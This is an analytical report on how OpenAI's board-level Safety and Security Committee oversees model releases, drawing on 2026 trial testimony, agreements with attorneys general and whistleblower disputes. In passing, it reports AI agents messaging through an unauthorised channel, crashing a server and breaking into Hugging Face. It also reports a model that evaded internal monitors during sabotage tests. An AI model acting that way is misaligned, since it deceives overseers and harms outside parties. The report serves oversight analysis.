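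In a dispute, the contract and the agreements should prevail over OpenAI's framework, because the company's leadership can rewrite the framework at any time. But staff preparing a launch are likely to work from the framework, and someone who follows it literally would treat the chief executive's approval as the last step. OpenAI could easily add a line requiring the SSC's written agreement before a major release. The company has not done so, which suggests that it has neglected the document or is reluctant to state the committee's right so plainly.

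The omission also affects who can enforce the committee's powers. OpenAI risks penalties under California's frontier AI law if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, but in that framework it promises only to show the SSC material changes to the document. Releasing a model without the committee's consent might therefore break OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general but not the framework, which is what the California law enforces.

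### Two formal requests for delay

For some time the public could not tell whether the committee had ever used its powers. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he declined to say whether it had done so, citing confidentiality. He also said that the agreements largely confirmed the authority it already had. If so, the attorneys general secured an existing power that OpenAI could otherwise have taken away.

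Kolter gave a fuller answer under oath in May 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. Kolter testified that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. On many other occasions, its questions or requests for more data before its final review had also delayed a model. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

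This is the best evidence that a committee of directors can delay the release of a frontier model. OpenAI wanted to release these models and waited because the committee asked. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that OpenAI does not launch until the committee has finished, which would give the approval right in clause 9 practical effect. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, since a committee that can delay a launch by asking for data seldom needs to refuse approval.

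However, Kolter did not name the models in the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes, and it is not publicly known how long the delays lasted or whether the company changed anything as a result. His description would fit either a two-day wait for a missing report or a two-month wait for a new safeguard. Management's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee or that the committee has never asked for anything very burdensome. Kolter also has an understandable interest in presenting the committee as effective. No published account shows the SSC refusing a model outright.

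### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was a harder case because it was the first model OpenAI released with a Critical rating for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now considered sufficient. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations, and paying customers were to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber capabilities for a smaller group of testers.

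The evidence for release was substantial. OpenAI tested whether Astra could be tricked into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. It refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to access forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

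But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It had more control over what its written reasoning revealed, and it sometimes escaped detection by the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. A director would have had to decide whether Astra's better behaviour made up for the difficulty of monitoring it. Since the 2025 framework had no standard for a Critical model, the decision depended on judgement, and the SSC was the obvious body to give a second opinion.

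Neither of OpenAI's two announcements mentions the committee. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relays a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. If that is right, the committee must have cleared Astra. If it has only a veto, it may have let the release go ahead without acting. OpenAI's explanation gives the framework as the basis for release, but does not show which of these happened, what the members read or whether anyone dissented.

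This silence matters more because, according to The Next Web (2026), neither the American government nor the European Union had to clear the model before launch. The SSC was the only body outside OpenAI's management whose agreement the company may have needed. OpenAI could reasonably keep the committee's deliberations private, since members speak more freely in confidence and the test results could help attackers. It could still publish the date the committee agreed and any conditions it set.

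### What the committee could reach in the Hugging Face incident

The incident behind OpenAI's August pause shows the limits of a power to stop releases. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's AI agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May 2026. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a safety test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber tests. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

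In these cases, staff were deciding how to test models inside the company, whether to watch them and when to start again after a fault, not whether to release them. The SSC probably had authority over such decisions, because its remit under clause 9 covers both the development and the deployment of models, and it can require safeguards. But it may not have known there was anything to decide. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures.

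A planned launch gives management a reason to brief the committee and sets a deadline for the committee's questions, but a strange result during a test does neither. OpenAI's 2024 commitments fit this pattern. They cover tests before major releases, reports on models in use and periodic briefings, but include no duty to immediately report a serious fault found during testing. A committee that met every week might have learned of the June activity in time, while one that met before launches would have learned of it only if somebody had thought to tell it.

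Because the danger came from models that no customer had, the incident is weak evidence of how the SSC uses its power to halt releases, and stronger evidence that this power is too narrow. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 partly address this by giving the committee access to the safety case for a frontier training run, but they give the veto to managers. The company has also said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation into the incident. This is a proper task for independent directors, but an awkward one if the investigation has to consider what the committee itself knew.

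The attorneys general of California and Delaware may find out more. California's is investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an undated review by critics of the restructuring. Delaware's Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in November 2026, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Both states can examine whether the safety commitments they secured a year earlier worked as intended, and a subpoena can require OpenAI to hand over minutes and briefings that the public has never seen.

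### Part-time members and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain, whose authors work for two advocacy groups, has followed the committee more closely than anyone else outside the company. In 2025 it called the approval right the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan. A year later, it rated OpenAI compliant with the clause on halting releases because of Kolter's testimony, but potentially noncompliant with the requirements to decide safety issues based only on the mission and to give the nonprofit enough resources.

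Its most practical criticism is that the committee's members are part-time and have no known staff of their own. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but by September 2026 it had no chief executive, and there was no public evidence that it had hired anyone to oversee the company. Taylor testified at the trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the two groups, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

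OpenAI's answer so far seems to be that the committee can draw on the company's staff. Leaders brief it, it meets regularly with the safety and security teams, and under clause 13 the Foundation's board makes the final decision in a dispute over what resources it reasonably needs. This gives members access to the people who know most about the models, but those people work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews, and a part-time director may not know which awkward questions to ask. The Foundation could employ two or three technical staff of its own for very little relative to its stake, which is worth almost $200 billion.

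The overlap between the two boards is a more basic problem. After the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the company chose this arrangement so that the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success would advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, because two boards with different members could give managers contradictory instructions, and directors who know the business can better judge what a delay would cost and whether a safeguard is practical.

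It also means that the same people represent both sides of the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who made up most of the committee, also served on the company's board. Clause 8 removes the formal conflict, because the law requires them to consider only the mission on safety matters in either role, but they will still have in mind any revenue forecast they approved as company directors. OpenAI must also train these directors every year in the duties they owe to each board, which may help them recognise a conflict but does not remove it.

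The overlap grew in July 2026, when David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both lead financial companies, joined both boards. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people. According to Not For Private Gain, their companies are significant customers of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, held shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. These ties give directors business reasons to want OpenAI to keep growing, though they do not show that anyone has voted improperly. The company's own board decides whether its directors count as independent.

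The Foundation has its own financial interest in the company. It received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI says this ties the money available for charity to the company's success. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the SSC towards speed. This is plausible but probably matters less than the committee members' ties to the business, which put more direct pressure on them. Members do not receive the Foundation's money, and a major accident would also reduce the value of its stake.

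Not For Private Gain's request that OpenAI publish the contract and the 2024 board resolution is harder to argue against. These documents would show whether a release must wait for the committee and what counts as a safety issue. They are unlikely to contain technical secrets, and OpenAI could redact any they did contain. The company has not explained why it keeps them private.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

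On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The Foundation announced that he, like Kolter, would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. It described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate.

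Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI systems may soon automate AI research and improve very quickly as a result, and that current training methods could lead them to seek power and hide what they have done. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years, and stressed that these were his beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. He thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

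He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it did what was needed, such as improving safeguards, slowing development where necessary, and being open about the evidence. He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. By that standard, his appointment proves little until the committee acts in a way outsiders can see.

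It does strengthen the committee. Kolter is no longer the only machine learning specialist among its known members, so management would find it harder to win an argument on technical authority alone. And a member who has publicly put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent would find it embarrassing to approve a model on weak evidence. But if the other four members remain, the two who sit only on the Foundation's board are still a minority on a committee of five. They could delay a model by asking questions, as the committee has done before, but to win a vote they would need the support of a member who sits on both boards.

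The appointment also limits Christiano's work for the American government. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models. He will now stay out of all its model evaluations and its work on OpenAI, so the government loses some of his expertise on the models it most needs to understand.

Christiano's arrival gave the Foundation a second director with no seat on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline. This clearly meets Delaware's requirement for two such directors. California's clause 14 refers to a "current" Foundation director, and *Our structure* promised that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. Both words suggest that OpenAI originally expected someone to leave the company's board, but nobody is known to have done so. *OpenAI Report Card* nevertheless accepts that Christiano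 meets the requirement, while noting that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

Clause 17 requires an annual report on the company's progress towards the mission. The first report had not appeared by September 2026, and there is no sign that OpenAI has published it since. The agreement sets no date for it, but a year after the restructuring it is at best late. A single page on the SSC, listing the releases it had reviewed and the delays it had requested, would answer many of the questions that Kolter's testimony raised.

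### Other AI companies

OpenAI appears to be the only frontier AI company with a committee of directors that can stop a release. None of the other six companies' 2025 frameworks mentions one. Anthropic's came closest, but required only that the board be told. Other companies could still have such a committee, because directors can create one by resolution without announcing it, and a framework may not mention its powers. OpenAI's own framework omits the SSC's power to halt a model. Any full board can also overrule its chief executive. OpenAI differs because particular directors have the job of reviewing a model before its release, and two attorneys general can ask whether they did so.

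## What directors are told before a release

The directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but they do not test models themselves. They rely on reports that employees write and managers deliver, so they can object only to dangers they have been told about. An approval right protects them if management sends nothing, because the release cannot go ahead without their consent. But if management sends a report that omits the worst result, the committee may approve the release in good faith, and an approval right is then no more useful than a veto.

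### How warnings get lost

At OpenAI, a finding may change hands four times between a tester and the SSC, passing through a team leader, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the chief executive. As an illustration, if nine in ten serious warnings got through each step, the directors would hear of only about two in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

Some filtering is unavoidable, because a handful of part-time directors cannot read everything a company's safety staff write. Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the managers who decide what to leave out may also have a launch date to meet, and a warning can disappear without anyone lying. "One attack in twenty got past the safeguard" can become "the safeguard stopped 95 per cent of attacks" in one summary and "no blocking issues" in the next.

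Information can also be lost before managers can report it to directors, as happened in the months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on the tests involved. A team noticed the agents' unauthorised messages in May but did not understand their significance, and OpenAI wiped the messages when it rebuilt the server that the agents had crashed.

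### ChatGPT's launch and the India test

Much of the public evidence on what OpenAI's directors knew comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. His lawyers used testimony from former directors and employees to argue that the nonprofit's board had lost control. The witnesses were under oath, but Musk owned a rival company, and the former directors among them had helped dismiss Altman in November 2023.

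Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She added that she was used to the board not being informed. Altman is not known to have answered this claim at the trial.

Management has a reasonable defence. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, it was built on a kind of model that outside developers could already use, and few people expected it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. Boards seldom hear about every minor launch. But the same facts show why directors can't rely on managers to choose which launches to tell them about. Management misjudged how important ChatGPT would be, and the board had no list of planned launches from which it might have formed its own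 view.

The next case involved a release that was supposed to have a formal review. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had set up a Deployment Safety Board with representatives from both companies. This board, which was not a board of directors, was meant to review the most capable new models before either company released them to users, much as the SAG now reviews test results for OpenAI alone.

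In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI had reviewed the model. Microsoft told The New York Times in 2024 that the test had not used OpenAI's technology, but later acknowledged that it had and that the board had not approved it. The test was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

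A small trial of a search engine probably put few people at risk, but it matters because OpenAI's directors could no longer assume that a model had been reviewed just because the rules required it. They also had no authority over Microsoft's staff. Information about a partner's use of a model has to pass from the partner to the developer before it can reach the developer's board, and both companies may have commercial reasons not to draw attention to a problem.

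### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, came out in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model from review by the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether she understood this to be true, she answered "No," Techyes (2026) reported. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer. His account did not match Altman's, so she made sure the model went through the review, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*.

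Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, also testified that he had wrongly claimed a legal exemption for GPT-4 Turbo. Sarkariforms' account of her testimony refers to a launch in India, which seems to confuse this dispute with the earlier Bing test.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, told the jury that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. As the local news site Piedmont Exedra pointed out, his opinion relied on facts that Molo still had to prove. If Murati did send the model for review, Molo's most serious claim is wrong, though Altman may still have given her false information.

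Altman denied the general charge of dishonesty, telling the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. A misunderstanding is possible here. A lawyer might say that an update to an approved model probably needs no new review, and a busy executive might repeat this as a firm ruling. But Murati found the discrepancy in just one conversation with Kwon, and the directors could not have known there was anything to check.

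McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure had depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Toner attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. She said the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, confided his own concerns. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, which he said was an attempt to keep the company from being destroyed.

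Sutskever was a director, so he could reach the board more easily than other staff. Yet he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If a founder with a board seat hesitated for that long, a junior tester is unlikely to go to a director after one bad result.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team studying the risks of artificial general intelligence, testified that she worried the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She left when the company dissolved her team in 2024. Directors without that experience may not recognize the importance of a report they receive, and a company that loses a specialist team may have nobody to write such reports. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed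 that the company's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's xAI, though she called this speculative.

### A verdict on time limits

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The judge had put two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman to the jury: breach of a charitable trust, which concerned the use of Musk's donations, and unjust enrichment. Microsoft faced a claim of aiding and abetting, which the judge said would fail if OpenAI was cleared. She did not ask the jury to set damages. Neither main claim required the jurors to decide whether Altman had misled the directors about a safety review, and the case ended on the time limit, without a decision on the merits. No court has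 therefore found that Altman deceived the board, but the verdict did not clear him of doing so. On this question, the trial left sworn testimony from several people who worked with him, his denial, and an unresolved conflict over what Kwon had said.

### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

OpenAI has since set up formal ways for employees to raise concerns, including an Integrity Line for anonymous reports, introduced in April 2024. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats concerns about model safety as a separate category. Employees should normally raise these with colleagues first. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team, which consults specialists and may pass the matter to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC. Compliance can also conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, in which case the matter does not have to reach any director. The policy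 does not list a way for employees to go directly to the SSC.

AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, welcomed the larger role for Compliance, which partly addressed its concern about conflicts of interest in the legal team. It was unclear to AIWI whether the specialists would come from inside or outside the company. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and usually to give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, even though a model may be about to be released.

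California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers do not have to share a report with a director or officer accused in it. This should stop Compliance from keeping the gravest reports from the board indefinitely. But much can happen with a frontier model in a quarter. OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a safety test on 27 June, and on 21 July the company announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

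The dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in autumn 2026 tested these arrangements. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. The Wall Street Journal reported the three departures on 1 October, and a week later the researchers published their letter to the SSC and the two advisory bodies.

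The two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the reason given was that she had read an executive's email. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that she had received access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

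OpenAI told NPR that all three dismissed researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, but it did not publish the details. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The leader also strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors inside the company.

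At least one researcher, Balesni, was talking to directors while he still had his job. He had worked on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", so the letter does not show that employees were unable to reach directors. But he understood this to be acceptable because senior people seemed supportive, and the three argued that the company's norms had changed without warning. They also mentioned a rumour about the sharing of a board-level memo, and said that nobody had put this allegation to them. Employees who hear such rumours may reasonably decide that contact with the board is dangerous, whether or not the rumours are true.

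OpenAI's policy would not have protected everything the researchers say they did. It protects good-faith reports to regulators, legislators and other public authorities, but METR is a private organisation, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Someone may therefore have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what they believed was their safety work. Korbak and his colleagues asked for clear rules on contact with outside organisations, which would help the company as much as its employees.

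They had written to the bodies responsible for overseeing safety, but the public replies came from the company's press account and the research leader. The SSC has not replied publicly. It may have looked into the matter privately, and directors have good reasons not to discuss individual employees. But the committee depends on safety staff speaking frankly, so it has a strong interest in finding out for itself whether OpenAI's account is true.

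### What better information would have changed

Directors can ask for more information without changing who decides on a release. Delaware law already lets them examine the company's records for purposes connected with their role, but a director has to know what to look for. A more useful information right would require management to send directors, without being asked, a calendar of planned launches (including tests by partners), the full test reports, and prompt notice of any serious fault. Management should also have to tell them whenever it decides that a model needs no review.

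With the calendar, OpenAI's directors would have known about ChatGPT before the public did, though they might well have let the release go ahead. The India test would have appeared on it only if Microsoft had been contractually required to tell OpenAI. If directors had been notified of the exemption claimed for GPT-4 Turbo, one of them could have asked Kwon whether he had granted it. But managers would still prepare the material, and an executive who wanted to mislead the board could send an incomplete calendar.

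The SSC has no known staff of its own. A few technical employees whom only the committee could hire or dismiss could check what management sends it by attending launch meetings, reading raw test results and speaking to engineers. One of them could have called Kwon, as Murati did, and told the directors his answer the same day. With access to the Deployment Safety Board's agenda, they might have noticed that the Bing test was missing. Outside assessors working inside the company could do some of the same work.

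Managers might come to treat the committee's staff as spies and stop speaking freely in front of them. This is a real problem, but a manageable one if the staff mostly ask for evidence and leave day-to-day decisions alone. The staff would also need a right of access, because management could otherwise leave them out of meetings.

Jonas Schuett proposed a more formal check in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal auditors test whether a company's controls work. They are employees, but they report to the board or its audit committee instead of to senior management. In the model Schuett draws on, operating managers are the first line of defence against a risk, specialists in risk and compliance are the second, and internal auditors are the third. He argues that auditors could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks,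 and receive reports from whistleblowers.

An auditor comparing the list of deployments with the Deployment Safety Board's approvals would probably have found the India test, though perhaps months later. An auditor could also have asked for proof that the monitors were running on each dangerous test, which might have exposed the gap before the Hugging Face attack. The ChatGPT launch is a weak argument for audits because there is no clear sign that anyone broke a rule in launching it.

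Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. That last condition is especially hard to meet in frontier AI, because few people understand the tests and those who do may prefer to build models. Audit is also better at finding repeated failures than at judging a model that is about to be released, so it can't replace staff who follow a particular release.

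A protected reporting line would let employees warn directors without going through the managers in between. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies, includes one answer that lists a board member or board committee among the people who can receive reports, so the idea is not unusual. In the earlier illustration, one warning in three failed to reach the directors. If a separate line caught half of those, they would hear about five warnings in six. The actual gain would be smaller where employees who are afraid to tell their managers are also afraid to use the separate line.

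Such a line might have brought Murati's concern about GPT-4 Turbo to the directors sooner. It would have helped with the Bing test only if an employee had known that the review was missing. To make the protection credible, OpenAI could require the SSC's chair to hear from both sides before the company dismisses anyone who works on safety. Under that rule, the committee would have seen the evidence against the three researchers in October 2026, while it could still affect the outcome. If the violations were as clear as OpenAI maintains, the committee's agreement would have helped the company justify its decision to the remaining staff.

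Written records are the easiest of these remedies to adopt. A lawyer who exempts a model from review should sign a short note giving the reason and send copies to the review body and the SSC. If Kwon had written such a note, nobody would have needed to reconstruct a conversation about GPT-4 Turbo in a courtroom more than two years later. Had there been no note, Altman's statement would not have been enough to exempt the model, and the review would have gone ahead. Copying test logs before rebuilding a server would also have preserved the agents' messages for investigators.

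People write more cautiously when they expect a court to read their words, and some will discuss the difficult parts by phone instead. A rule that exemptions are valid only in writing largely solves this problem, because an executive who wants one has to produce the document.

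## Who appoints and removes the directors

Even a well-informed board relies on the chief executive to carry out its decisions. If the chief executive releases a model that the directors voted to hold back, the directors can go to court or replace the chief executive, but a court may act too late to matter. Their control over releases therefore depends on whether the company would still function, and they would still hold their seats, a week after they dismissed the chief executive.

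In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, so a chief executive they like can usually outlast an unfriendly board. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to avoid this by letting a separate body, set up to serve a mission, choose all or most of the directors. Under an earlier version of this arrangement, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and most of them then lost their seats.

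### Five days in November 2023

At that time the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole organisation. It had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. Brockman was not at the meeting. The directors removed him as chairman but wanted him to stay as president.

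Fan and Nguyen quote the board as saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The directors said they reached this view after a deliberative review, but gave no example. Brockman resigned the same day. By his account, the only manager who knew of the decision in advance was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the directors made interim chief executive.

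By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and news reports said the board wanted both men back. On Sunday the board instead appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch, and Murati returned to her old job.

Microsoft announced on Monday that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research lab. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the board reinstated them and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

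Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. He and Brockman got their jobs back but not their seats on the board. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chair of a new board. Its other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to stay. Altman rejoined the board later.

### Legal power without practical power

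The directors acted within their legal powers. They ran a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so neither Microsoft nor any other investor could vote them out. If they had refused to resign, they would have kept control of OpenAI, but it might have had only about 30 employees left.

Microsoft's offer made that threat believable because several hundred people could move together and continue much the same research at a company that was already funding a good part of it. If they had needed to look for work separately, many would probably have stayed. Microsoft could therefore make the dismissal pointless even though it had no vote on it.

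Because only the directors could fill board seats, those who were leaving still had some bargaining power over who replaced them. The employees had demanded that the whole board resign and had asked for Taylor and Will Hurd, a former member of Congress, as the new lead directors. They got Taylor but not Hurd, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman and Brockman lost theirs.

The two sides still disagreed about the reasons for the dismissal when they testified in 2026. A source quoted in press reports at the time of the dismissal described a clash of cultures in which Altman and Brockman favoured commercial growth, while Sutskever and his allies favoured the nonprofit's mission. The employees who signed the letter accused the directors of incompetence, said their handling of the dismissal had put the company's work at risk, and rejected the suggestion that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

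The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that the review found a breakdown in trust. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They had removed him hurriedly, without warning important partners or giving him a chance to answer their concerns, and had not expected to destabilise the company. WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

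That last finding makes November 2023 a less direct test of control over releases than people often assume. No model was waiting for approval, and the directors did not tell the staff that one was dangerous. But the finding is compatible with the former directors' testimony, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive partly over what he told it about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is unsafe.

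The directors might have done better with a clearer case. Employees knew the chief executive, and nobody would explain the accusation against him. If the board had published a test result showing that a model could help someone attack a power grid, some of the 670 employees who signed might have hesitated. The directors could also have spoken to Microsoft first and chosen an interim chief executive who would not side with Altman. Another board could avoid these mistakes by preparing better, but it would find it harder to change a frontier AI company's dependence, in large part, on employees who can leave and computers that another company supplies.

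### The OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares

The OpenAI Foundation has more detailed rights over the company than the nonprofit's board had in 2023. These rights come from a special class of shares, Class N. Under clause 2 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares. The board can also remove directors, and only it can decide to give up the shares.

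Clause 7 protects this position by requiring the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change. The company needs approval to change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines, or to sell itself or a material part of its assets. It also needs approval to issue more Class N shares, to create other shares that can vote in director elections, or to amend its charter or bylaws in a way that would particularly harm the holder of Class N.

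As an exception to the rule on voting shares, the company can issue Class B shares in an acquisition, or authorise more of them, without asking the Foundation. This suggests that Class B shares carry some kind of vote in the election of directors, since the exception would otherwise be unnecessary. The agreement doesn't explain how such a vote fits with the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors. The vote may concern removal, since clause 2 describes only the power to appoint as "sole". If other shareholders can remove directors, the Foundation could choose the replacements but could not guarantee that they would stay.

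Clause 19 requires the Foundation to give California's Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. It must also give notice before letting either headquarters leave California. A notice counts as filed only if it includes all the material facts. The Foundation must pay for any experts the Attorney General hires to study it. The Attorney General has no right to refuse these changes, but three weeks is enough time to prepare a lawsuit.

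These protections are strong against an outside takeover but much weaker against a chief executive whom the directors support, because the two boards overlap. If the company's directors let Altman release a model that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had halted, the Foundation could replace them all. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be voting on whether to remove themselves from the company's board, since only Kolter and Christiano don't sit on it. The same nine would also decide, as Foundation directors, whether to approve changes they had proposed as company directors.

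A board in this position has one advantage over the board of 2023. Its directors have a duty to consider only the mission in safety matters. They can therefore truthfully tell investors who pressure them that they are not allowed to give way, although no legal duty can make the employees stay.

### Anthropic's trust and its trustees

At Anthropic, a body separate from the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the challenges of transformative AI, with five members who have no financial stake in the company. The trust was designed to elect more directors over time, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven. Filling one of those four seats requires an additional approval.

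The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed indefinitely. Anthropic has said that the trustees consult the company about new members. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. A listed company would normally need independent directors on that committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which Nasdaq exempts from that rule. Management therefore learns of a proposed trustee before the appointment and can object, though it has no known veto.

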